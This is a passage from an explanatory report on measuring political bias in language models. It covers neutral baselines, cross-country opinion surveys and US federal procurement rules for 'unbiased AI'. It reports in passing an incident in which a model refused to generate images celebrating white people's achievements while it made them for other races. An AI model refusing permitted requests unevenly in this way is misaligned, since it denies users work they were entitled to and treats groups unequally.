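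Many of the statements are neither true nor false, so the results don't show that left-leaning statements are truer. In one pair, the first statement favors more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the second favors less regulation to promote innovation and growth. No fact makes either one correct. The results on taxes and the death penalty also count against the idea that left-leaning statements are truer. If a high score meant that a position was true, the experiment would have shown that the right is correct about the death penalty.

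Fulay and colleagues looked for other causes of the lean. Before training, they removed political content, which made up about 2 percent of one collection and less than 1 percent of the others. They also checked whether true statements and left-leaning statements shared superficial wording patterns, by training a simple program that used only sequences of up to three words. The program showed a similar lean for the facts that models had written, but not for the other three collections. They could not explain most of the lean.

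Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI* suggests that even carefully checked collections of facts may not be fully objective, or that the models may already associate truth with certain political views before the extra training. For example, a base model may have been trained on many encyclopedias and academic articles that are reliable and written mostly by people on the left. Training it further to prefer statements that resemble reliable text could then raise the scores of left-leaning opinions.

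The left-leaning political statements may also have been more clearly partisan than the right-leaning ones. GPT-3.5 wrote all of them, and another model gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 81 percent of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only 65 percent of being conservative. Fulay and colleagues also leave open whether training for truth produces more of a lean than training for some other goal. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that training for truth in particular caused the lean.

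Later evidence is consistent with the accuracy explanation but doesn't establish it. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice questionnaire, and found the strongest preference for left-leaning parties in the larger models. Larger models generally answer factual questions more accurately, but they also answer questionnaires less randomly. Random answers tend to land near the centre, so a lean would grow with size even if it had nothing to do with facts. The language of the questions also affected the models' political views. The facts are the same in German and English, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation unless the models were also more accurate in one language than in the other.

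A better test would use questions on which the evidence favours the right. If models lean left because they are accurate, more accurate models should move right on those questions. There is some support for this in economics, where Gürdal and Torul found that most models reasoned more like the market-oriented economists on a panel than like the interventionist ones.

### Is the model judging the claim or the speaker?

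Chatbots now check political claims on a large scale. *@Grok Is This True?* analysed about 1.67 million requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, which matches the pattern in Community Notes.

The ratings were far from perfect, however. The two chatbots agreed on only 52.6 percent of the posts they both checked. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 percent of the time. Users also chose which posts to check, and those from both parties were more likely to ask about Republicans' posts.

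A chatbot that can see who wrote a post might also rate the claim by its author instead of its content. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) cites earlier audits in which a speaker's party changed models' judgments of identical content. If a model rates a true statement as less credible when a Republican makes it, the lower rating is bias, even if other Republicans have made many false statements.

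AlDahoul and Zaki used a good way to test for this in their own study, although they varied the speaker's job rather than party. They attributed each of 800 fact-checked claims to versions of the same person with different occupations, such as a line cook and an accountant. None of the seven commercial models they tested doubted the people in lower-status jobs more. Because the claim stays the same, any difference in the verdicts must come from the speaker, and nobody has to decide how many true claims each party makes.

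### Slanted sources

A conservative can accept that models repeat their sources faithfully but still object to the sources. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that every model it tested scored left and libertarian on the Political Compass, and attributed this mainly to training data, which may overrepresent Western, progressive views. If so, different companies' models may agree because they learned from the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

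The objection is weaker against the social media studies, since Mosleh and his colleagues used politically balanced raters and Community Notes requires agreement between raters who usually disagree. It is stronger against a chatbot's free-form answers. Suppose ten sound studies examine a policy, five favourable and five not, and journalists mostly report the favourable ones. A model that learned from the coverage could accurately describe each study it mentions and still give a misleading picture of the evidence.

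Training data may not be the main cause, however. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that the lean comes mostly from the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Faulborn and colleagues' results fit this view, since the base models they tested scored near zero and the assistants scored further left.

Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, attribute the liberal lean to both stages of training. They gave 12 scales of political attitudes to a small Llama model before and after it was trained as an assistant, and the assistant's answers were 11 percent more liberal on average. But much of this difference came from one scale about sexism, on which the base model strongly agreed with every statement, as would a model that agrees with everything. Without that scale, the average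 difference falls to about 3 percent.

### Values presented as facts

The conservative reply is strongest when "reality" includes value judgments. One of Fulay and colleagues' pairs of statements mixes value judgments with factual claims. The left-leaning one is that investment in clean energy will create jobs and a more sustainable future, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. Subsidies could both create jobs and distort the market. Whether the money is wasted depends partly on how much one values the results.

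Hagendorff makes the most ambitious case that a left lean is not a fault. Developers want models to be honest and harmless, and he argues that both goals push models to the left. Honest models accept the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right are more likely to reject. Harmless models avoid prejudice and exclusion, which reflects the importance progressives place on care and fairness. Companies' guidelines do not tell models to honour authority, loyalty or tradition, which matter more to conservatives. Hagendorff concludes that the lean is a predictable result of good training and that calling it "bias" is a mistake.

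The part about honesty is a factual claim, and it is correct where the consensus is strong. Hagendorff supports it with Fulay and colleagues' result and suggests that accepting the science on subjects like climate probably explains the lean. But Fulay and colleagues removed explicitly political content before training, could not identify the cause, and found the opposite preference on taxes.

The part of the argument about harmlessness depends on values. Hagendorff counts lower military spending and less inequality among the better outcomes he associates with left-wing governments. A conservative might reply that a strong army prevents wars, which is a factual claim, or that inequality is acceptable if people earned their incomes fairly, which is a value judgment. Accuracy doesn't explain any part of the lean that comes from harmlessness.

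The word "inevitability" also seems too strong. A model can state the evidence on climate change plainly without recommending a carbon tax, and it can refuse to insult people without taking a position on immigration. In the replication of the *Washington Post*'s test, graders rated about four-fifths of Claude Opus 4.8's answers as even-handed, so a model can evidently be honest and harmless without taking sides on many value questions.

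### The view from behind the veil

Neuman and colleagues also object to the word "bias", but they defend the lean on grounds of fairness rather than accuracy. They asked seven models to rank five moral concerns from a theory associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. All seven put care first and fairness second. The team then gave the models the 12 scales of political attitudes. On average, the models' answers were 13 percent more liberal than their own estimates of how a typical American would answer, but models can be badly wrong about public opinion.

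The team attribute this "liberal tilt" to training on democratic discourse that emphasises individual rights. They would reserve "bias" for prejudice and distorted thinking, and call a different emphasis among moral principles an epistemic difference. The distinction is useful, because a model can value fairness highly without being prejudiced against conservatives. But whatever the lean is called, a user who gives more weight to loyalty or authority would still find that the model's recommendations tend to favour other people's priorities.

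Neuman and colleagues' more original suggestion draws on John Rawls, who proposed that fair principles are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own race, class, sex or talents. Someone who might turn out to be poor or disabled has a reason to protect people who are. Neuman and colleagues point out that a language model has no class or sex in the way a person does, and that its answers tend to favor the best outcome for everyone concerned. They suggest that these answers may therefore resemble the choices people would make behind the veil.

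The analogy has a weakness. Rawls's veil hides people's identities so that they can't favour themselves. A model has no such identity, but each person who wrote its training text or rated its answers had one. If most of them were educated city-dwellers in Western countries, as Neuman and colleagues say of the text's sources, the model can reproduce their priorities without having interests of its own.

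Philosophers also disagree about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Rawls thought they would give priority to the worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi, who had proposed a similar thought experiment earlier, thought they would maximise average welfare. Robert Nozick rejected Rawls's approach for ignoring how people came to own what they have. These disputes are about justice, so a more accurate model could not resolve them by checking more facts. Neuman and colleagues also say that models are "not quite there yet", because the training data are incomplete and unrepresentative.

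## Can international opinion be the neutral point?

Many of the baselines discussed so far come from the United States, yet companies offer the same models in Lagos, Jakarta and São Paulo. The American median voter is a reasonable reference point for Americans arguing over American policy, but for a Brazilian asking about abortion or a Kenyan asking about taxes, the centre of American politics is just one foreign country's opinion.

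The obvious alternative is to measure bias against opinion around the world. Every user's country could then influence the baseline, and a political swing in one country would usually move it only a little.

### GlobalOpinionQA

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt from Anthropic to compare a model with opinion in many countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Both sources record how people in each country answered.

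The team put the questions to one of Anthropic's own models and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then compared these probabilities with each country's percentages. The similarity score for a question is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, and a country's overall score is the average over all questions. If p is the model's probability for an option, q is the country's share and m is the average of the two, then:

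distance = √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m))

Identical answers give a distance of 0, and answers with no overlap give a distance of 1. If a country splits evenly between "yes" and "no" and the model always says "yes", the distance is about 0.56 and the similarity 0.44. Unlike the Wasserstein distance that Santurkar and colleagues used, this measure ignores the order of the options.

The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. It was also far more certain than the public in any of these countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, whereas 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose it.

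Durmus and colleagues then asked the model how someone from a named country would respond. Its answers moved closer to that country's, but sometimes reflected a stereotype. About 31 percent of Russians, and a similar share of Americans, said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model gave that option a probability of 74 percent. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5 percent, although 42 percent of Russians had chosen it. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

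### Newer models and more countries

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) repeated the exercise with 144 World Values Survey questions, 66 countries and newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each model to state percentages for the options and scored the results with Santurkar and colleagues' formula. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was not especially close to China. It scored 0.90 with the United States and 0.89 with Chile, but only 0.79 with Egypt and Myanmar.

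Prompting in the local language now brought models closer to the country's opinion in more than 82 percent of 240 comparisons, though usually by a small amount. With no other guidance, DeepSeek-V3's score for China rose from 0.80 in English to 0.85 in Chinese, while GPT-5's score for Germany barely changed.

Liu and colleagues also suggest the average of human opinion as a target for models that serve everyone. Under this baseline, a country can be far from the model simply because its opinions are far from everyone else's. They therefore compared each country's similarity to DeepSeek-R1 with its similarity to the human average. The United States was about as close to the model as to the average, and some other rich countries were closer to the model. Most countries were closer to the average, including Chile, whose high score had made it look well represented.

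An international average can be far from the opinion of every country it includes. When the World Values Survey asked people to choose between freedom and security, 70 percent of Americans chose freedom and 90 percent of Jordanians chose security. If the other 10 percent of Jordanians chose freedom, the average of the two countries is 40 percent for freedom, which is 30 points away from both.

### Is the world to the left of America?

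People who say that American politics is to the right of the world's are often thinking of health care. In 2020, Pew Research Center found that 63 percent of Americans thought the federal government was responsible for making sure everyone had health coverage, including 88 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans. In the 2023 British Social Attitudes survey, 91 percent of respondents said the National Health Service should definitely or probably be free when people need it. The questions differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. But conservative parties in most rich countries accept universal coverage, so American conservatives are unusual in opposing it.

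Much of the world is more conservative than the United States on sexuality and religion. Pew's 2019 survey of 34 countries covered both topics.

| Share who agree | Sweden | United States | India | Nigeria | Median of 34 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society should accept homosexuality | 94% | 72% | 37% | 7% | 52% |
| Belief in God is necessary to be moral | 9% | 44% | 79% | 93% | 45% |

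Switching to an international baseline would therefore make a model look further right on health care and further left on homosexuality. A single left-right score would hide most of these shifts. In the invented example below, negative numbers mean left-leaning.

| | Health care | Homosexuality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| American median | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World median | -3 | +4 | +0.5 |
| Model's position | -1 | -1 | -1 |
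| Bias from American median | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Bias from world median | +2 | -5 | -1.5 |

The two averages differ by only half a point, even though changing the baseline reversed the model's measured bias on one subject and made it five times as large on the other.

Some differences between countries don't fit on a left-right scale. More than 95 percent of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, compared with about 60 percent of Americans, and neither answer is associated with a political party.

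### Countries, people or users?

Pew's two medians count each country once, so Sweden has as much influence as India. The alternatives are to count each person or each chatbot user once. The example below uses seven of Pew's countries and United Nations population estimates for 2025. The numbers of chatbot users are invented.

| Country | Belief in God necessary to be moral | Population (millions) | Users (millions, invented) |
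|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 9% | 11 | 5 |
| France | 15% | 67 | 25 |
| United Kingdom | 20% | 70 | 30 |
| Canada | 26% | 40 | 15 |
| United States | 44% | 347 | 150 |
| India | 79% | 1,464 | 100 |
| Indonesia | 96% | 286 | 30 |

Canada is the middle country in this order. Weighting each country by population puts the middle in India, and weighting by number of users puts it in the United States.

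| What counts once | Middle position | Overall share who say belief is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Each country | Canada, 26% | 41% |
| Each person | India, 79% | 71% |
| Each user | United States, 44% | 53% |

A model that treated the question as evenly balanced would be more religious than the average country and much less religious than the average person.

Counting each person once seems the fairest of the three, since it gives a Swede and an Indian the same weight. But it also makes the result depend heavily on a few very large countries. Pew's 2019 survey did not cover China, where an earlier Pew survey found that only 14 percent thought belief in God necessary. Adding China's 1.4 billion people to the table would cut the overall share from 71 to 49 percent and move the middle person from India to the United States.

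Weighting each country's opinion by its number of users matches the baseline to the people who receive the answers, but it gives the most influence to countries where people can afford devices and subscriptions. The baseline would also change whenever a company entered a new market, and it would exclude anyone whose government or supplier blocks the service.

### Asking the same model in another language

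A model's position can change with the language of the questions. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass test in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. All five scored on the economic left in every language, but how far left they scored varied. GPT-5.2 scored -5.7 on economics in English and -7.4 in French. The much older GPT-3.5 was closer to the centre in French, scoring -5.7 in English and -0.9 in French.

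These shifts were large enough to change the models' order. Mistral Large was to the right of GPT-5.2 on economics in English (-4.9 against -5.7) but to its left in Spanish (-6.6 against -5.8). Of the ten pairs of models, four or five swapped places when the language changed from English, depending on the language and the axis. Some of these pairs were almost level in English, so their swaps mean little. Still, anyone who says that one model is to the left of another needs to give the language, even though the comparison doesn't require a neutral point.

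To check whether poor translation explained the shifts, the researchers repeated the test with independent machine translations, and 12 of the 13 clearest shifts remained. Results from other studies are mixed. In *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), average stance scores ranged from -2.5 in Portuguese to +1.2 in Northern Sotho, with English at -1.1. But Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that used voting advice statements in five Western European languages and found almost no overall difference. Consistency also varies by model. On Swiss referendums, Barmettler found that GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in four languages on 98 percent of votes, while Mistral did so on 50 percent.

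These shifts don't show that models adopt the views of each language's speakers. Debevc and colleagues found that language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the Political Compass. But a model told to play a left-libertarian stayed closer to that corner than to the opposite one in every language they tried. They treat language as a source of measurement error rather than as proof of cultural adaptation.

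### Does the developer's country matter?

Whether international opinion can be the neutral point depends on the questions asked. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang et al., 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. In one of its two questionnaires, taken from the World Values Survey, models and people rated how justifiable 19 actions were, including divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty. Models from both countries answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On a scale from -1 to +1, their similarity to Americans was on average 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly.

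The other questionnaire, on moral values, is a weaker guide to national differences. Even the average Chinese participant's answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other Chinese people, but the models' tilt towards Americans was larger.

Models' judgments of political figures differ by developer. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 people in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. The prompts did not mention politics. Each model then rated how favourable its own descriptions were. American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models writing in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

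The two results are compatible. Chinese and American models may learn similar attitudes to divorce from overlapping training text, but text about Hong Kong's opposition differs sharply between Chinese and English, and Chinese law adds its own requirements. A developer's country is therefore a poor guide to a model's general values, but it is a good reason to check for bias on subjects where that country's government has a position.

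Buyl and colleagues decline to say which models are neutral. They doubt that ideological neutrality is well defined, and cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who prefers open competition between viewpoints to a search for one that stands above them. Users would then need to consult models from several countries, which few people have time to do.

### Indian parties and international conflicts

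Results about American parties don't apply neatly to other countries. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Western Politics*, gave six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the party or leader named, and asked which was more plausible. In the American pairs, the models linked Democrats with positive descriptions 600 times and Republicans 48 times. In the Indian pairs, the BJP, the governing Hindu nationalist party, had both the most positive and the most negative associations.

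The American figures exaggerate the size of the lean, because models seldom refused to choose, and a faint preference counts as much as a strong one if it always tips the choice the same way. The BJP's result may largely reflect its prominence, since models have read more about it, good and bad, than about its rivals. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which has an interest in finding faults because it sells AI security tools. But the contrast between the countries is informative, because anyone who assumed that models favour the left everywhere would have predicted a clearly negative result for the BJP.

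For disputes between countries, researchers can test whether a model treats both sides equally, without having to define a world centre. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used 61 scenarios involving crimes such as aggression and genocide, and swapped the countries' names. In one version Russia attacks Ukraine, and in the other Ukraine attacks Russia, with every other fact the same. Each model had to classify the act legally, rate its severity and defend each side. A model grader then scored the differences between the two sets of answers from 0 to 15.

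Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the researchers also set a baseline using pairs of fictional countries and pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models treated pairs in conflict or tension less evenly than these control pairs, by between 0.5 points (Google's Gemma 4) and 2.1 points (the smaller of two Qwen models from Alibaba, a Chinese company). Both Qwen models were especially uneven when China was involved, often rejecting the scenario as false for one country but not for the other.

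A model may have reason to treat one version as less plausible, since Russia invaded Ukraine and not the reverse. That is a weak justification here, because the user stated the facts and asked only how the law applies to them. The test is a good check for double standards, but it can't establish what position a model should take on questions that involve no second country, such as abortion.

### Opinion under censorship

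A survey records only the opinions that people will share with an interviewer. In countries that punish dissent, some respondents will hide their views, and others will never have heard the opposing case. Some questions also go unasked. Haslett and colleagues note that the World Values Survey has no Chinese answers to some questions about security and political regimes. An international baseline would count the remaining answers as public opinion.

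Governments can influence the models as well as the surveys. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in a large public collection of training text matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. The researchers also gave a small Llama model extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answers.

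Commercial models show a matching pattern. Waight and colleagues report that human raters who compared answers to the same political questions found the Chinese version more favourable to China than the English one in 75 percent of cases. Across 37 countries, models were also more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. That result is a correlation, and the cause is disputed. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon and a co-author, 2026) traces geopolitical bias to the later stages of training, with the language of the prompt amplifying it. State media and later training could both contribute, since the Llama experiment shows that state media can change a model, but not that it accounts for every difference between commercial models' answers.

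Leaving out countries without a free press would exclude China's 1.4 billion people and many others, and researchers would have to choose a cutoff for press freedom. The resulting baseline may be worth measuring, but it would represent opinion in democracies rather than the whole world.

### Majorities, rights and elections

Censorship doesn't explain every majority opinion that people find uncomfortable. When 7 percent of Nigerians say that society should accept homosexuality, fear may lower the figure, but few people would suppose that most Nigerians secretly think it should. People who believe in gay rights don't think those rights depend on a vote. The purpose of a right is to protect people from majorities, so using world opinion instead of one country's doesn't answer their objection.

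Developers could take their baseline from international agreements instead of surveys. Durmus and colleagues mention that Anthropic based some of its model's training principles on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948 with no votes against and eight abstentions. The declaration has broad formal support, but it isn't neutral between today's parties. It includes a right to medical care, which many American conservatives would dispute, and doesn't mention sexual orientation.

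Another problem with using international opinion is that only a country's own voters choose its government. Suppose an American asks whether Washington should guarantee health insurance. A model that answered from the centre of world opinion would push an American debate towards the preferences of people who won't vote on the policy, pay for it or live with the result. The national median is a better neutral point for a question like this. Foreign opinion should count for more on questions such as carbon emissions or war, because foreigners bear some of the consequences. Even on those questions, there is no world election whose median voter could define the neutral point.

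### A separate baseline for each country

If national voters should decide national questions, a model could use the baseline of each user's country. Its answers to Swedish users would be measured against Swedish politics, much as Bruinsma and colleagues compared models with Sweden's parties, and its answers to Indian users against Indian politics.

The model would first have to estimate where the centre of international opinion is, and models estimate opinion much more accurately for some countries than for others. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, asked nine older open models to answer survey questions as people from 59 countries. The models were generally more accurate for richer countries. One predicted that about 40 percent of both Americans and Iraqis would say they trust their family completely, which was 20 points too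 low for Americans and more than 55 too low for Iraqis. Another, prompted in English, predicted that 100 percent of Jordanians would choose freedom over security. Prompted in Arabic, it predicted that 79 percent would choose security, much closer to the actual 90 percent.

Giving models a country's real answers to related questions generally made them more accurate and narrowed the gap between countries. So a developer could probably build better national baselines from surveys than from a model's own estimates, at least where good surveys exist. Language alone would be an unreliable guide to which baseline to use. Someone writing in Spanish could be in Spain, Mexico or Texas, and migrants may want answers about the country they left or the one they live in.

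National baselines would also make bias harder for users to notice. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that people who use a model in one language can't see what it tells people in another, so they can't object to the difference. If a model gave Turks and Greeks different accounts of Cyprus, each matched to local opinion, both groups might rate it as fair. There is no case for such differences on factual questions, such as how well a vaccine works, because the answers don't change from one country to another.

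A more limited approach is to keep the facts the same everywhere and use the country only to decide which views to include. An American who asks about universal health coverage would get a full case against it, while a Swede would get more about how to run and fund it. But a rule that a view must have at least 30 percent support, like the one in the replication of the *Washington Post*'s test, would remove the case for accepting homosexuality from answers in Nigeria, where gay people may have few other places to find it.

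## What standard do US government purchasing rules set?

If each country needs its own baseline, its government could try to set one. The US government has made rules about political bias in the language models it buys, beginning with Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The order covers only federal purchases and says the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private market. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it easier to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government.

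### What the executive order counts as neutral

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) requires agencies to buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

Under the truth-seeking principle, the baseline is the evidence, whichever party it helps. Models must be truthful when users want facts or analysis. They must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

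The ideological neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into them, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

In Patten's terms, this standard is largely neutrality of intention. A model could be well to the left of the median voter and still comply if its developer didn't create the lean on purpose. Bias scores are therefore weak evidence of a violation, because a deliberate lean and an accidental one can produce the same score.

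The order also makes an exception for judgments that users can see, and it allows vendors to meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Read literally, this would let a developer give its model partisan instructions as long as it published them, which is closer to a labelling rule than to a requirement of neutrality.

The order illustrates the problem with three incidents, and each implies a different baseline. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images, which contradicted the historical record. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, which fails a test of equal treatment. A third gave the answer that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. That question is about values, and the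 answer looks absurd because almost everyone would rank the two harms the other way round, so the baseline is something like shared moral judgment.

All the concepts that the order lists under DEI, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, are associated with the left. The words "such as" allow for other examples, so a model secretly instructed to favour Republicans would also break the rule. But the order gives officials looking for violations far more guidance about left-wing bias than about right-wing bias. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the order was mainly aimed at DEI, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

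The administration's main reason for the order is accuracy. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection from answers that ideology has distorted "at the cost of accuracy". The order adds that Americans will rely on AI to learn and to follow the news, and that the government has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice truth to an agenda. Accuracy is a good reason to reject a model that draws Vikings incorrectly, but it is less helpful where a concept on the list includes claims that evidence can test.

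### A memo without a passing score

In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies. Its memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Axios observed that the memo reads more like ordinary guidance for high-risk contracts.

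Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and testing, guides for users, and a way for users to give feedback on answers that violate the principles. If the planned use calls for it, they may also ask for system prompts, details of content filters, and any changes the developer made to comply with other governments' rules. They may also ask for the results of bias evaluations. The memo's example is testing pairs of prompts on political topics, as Anthropic does.

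The memo doesn't define the political centre or set a passing score. If one vendor reports 95 percent for even-handedness and another 66 percent, roughly the range in Anthropic's 2025 comparison, an official has no rule for deciding whether either is good enough. The scores might not be comparable, because each vendor can design its own test and choose topics on which its model does well. Agencies can ask for the method as well as the result, but they would need staff who can spot a lopsided set of prompt pairs.

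Agencies must also let their staff report answers that break the principles. Perceived slant can therefore affect enforcement without the safeguards of a survey, because one employee who dislikes an answer can file a complaint.

OMB leaves agencies some room to judge which principles matter for a given tool. For example, it expects truth-seeking to be more relevant than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

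### GSA and the Pentagon diverge

Agencies then had to write their own terms. The Energy Department issued its instructions in May, in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). In the autumn, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, took different approaches.

GSA's first draft, in March 2026, named DEI as a prohibited dogma, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the June draft still required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and banned contractors from introducing partisan or ideological bias through training data, system prompts or other methods.

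After more than 75 public comments, GSA removed most of this. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) quotes the final clause, which requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users want facts. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty. A contractor can make reasonable efforts even if its model sometimes gets a fact wrong or leans to one side.

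The government may still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. It may also suspend use of the model at any time.

The Pentagon kept both principles. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had written in January that the department must not use models with ideological "tuning", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. A 20 October memo provided templates for writing the principles into contracts. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the memo calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the wording. According to MeriTalk, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that appears to break the principles.

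| | GSA's June draft | GSA's final clause | Pentagon templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | Model must be truthful | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy | Truth-seeking principle |
| Ideology | Ban on intentionally introducing partisan or ideological judgments | No such ban, but government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | Ideological neutrality principle |
| If the government objects | It may suspend use until the contractor fixes the problem, or end the contract | It may suspend use at any time | Contractor has 15 business days to respond |

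GSA's retreat appears to conflict with the executive order, which requires agencies to include compliance with both principles in every new contract for a language model. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, acknowledged in Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026) that the order limited what GSA could do, but she thought the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is". The government can still request documents and test methods related to the principles. Agencies that buy through GSA also remain subject to the order and the memo, so some may add the principles to their own purchases, and a vendor could then face two standards for the same model.

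The GSA clause took effect on 19 October for new solicitations. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that GSA has also announced plans to add the clause to its Schedule contracts, the standing agreements from which agencies place orders. The wording could still change, because MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* says that formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comment.

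### When an accurate answer sounds partisan

Suppose a federal employee asks a chatbot who pays for US tariffs. The accurate answer, that Americans pay most of the cost, contradicts President Trump and supports the Democrats' position. Truth-seeking requires the model to give that answer, and ideological neutrality allows it because reporting evidence is neither manipulation nor a partisan judgment. The vendor should also make sure the answer identifies what is uncertain and doesn't add the unrequested opinion that the tariffs are a bad policy.

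The order does not define "neutral" as an even split between the parties, so its wording gives vendors no reason to soften an accurate answer.

A harder case is evidence that bears on a concept the order lists as ideology. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with white-sounding names received about 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A model asked about hiring discrimination should be able to cite this result, but an official might see the citation as promoting "unconscious bias" or "systemic racism". A careful answer would include the gap, the smaller gap found in a later and much larger experiment, and the caveat that neither experiment shows whether the employers' bias was unconscious. Leaving the evidence out might avoid a complaint, but it would violate the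 truth-seeking principle.

The vendor decides first, when it trains and configures the model, and the government then decides whether an answer complies. The Pentagon's procedure allows three weeks, which should be enough to change a system prompt or send evidence that the disputed answer is correct, but probably not to retrain a large model. OMB tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to the contract, so that agencies can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A contractor can challenge a termination before a board of contract appeals or in court, but a suspension under GSA's clause doesn't require proof that the model was biased. Neither the order nor the memo gives scientists or an independent panel a role in judging accuracy.

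### Vague terms and political pressure

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three other civil society groups said in comments on GSA's June draft that it used terms such as "objectivity" and "historical accuracy" without explaining how to measure them. They argued, according to EPIC (2026), that an administration could use undefined terms and its own benchmarks to pressure developers into changing their models to suit its politics.

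GSA's final clause addresses part of this objection. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the four groups, told Will that it offers "less opportunity for political weaponization", though an official could still try to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another of the groups, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. "Unsolicited" is easier to interpret than "ideological". If a user asks how many engineers are women, a plea for quotas is unsolicited, but officials could reasonably disagree about whether explaining why the number is low counts as ideology or useful context.

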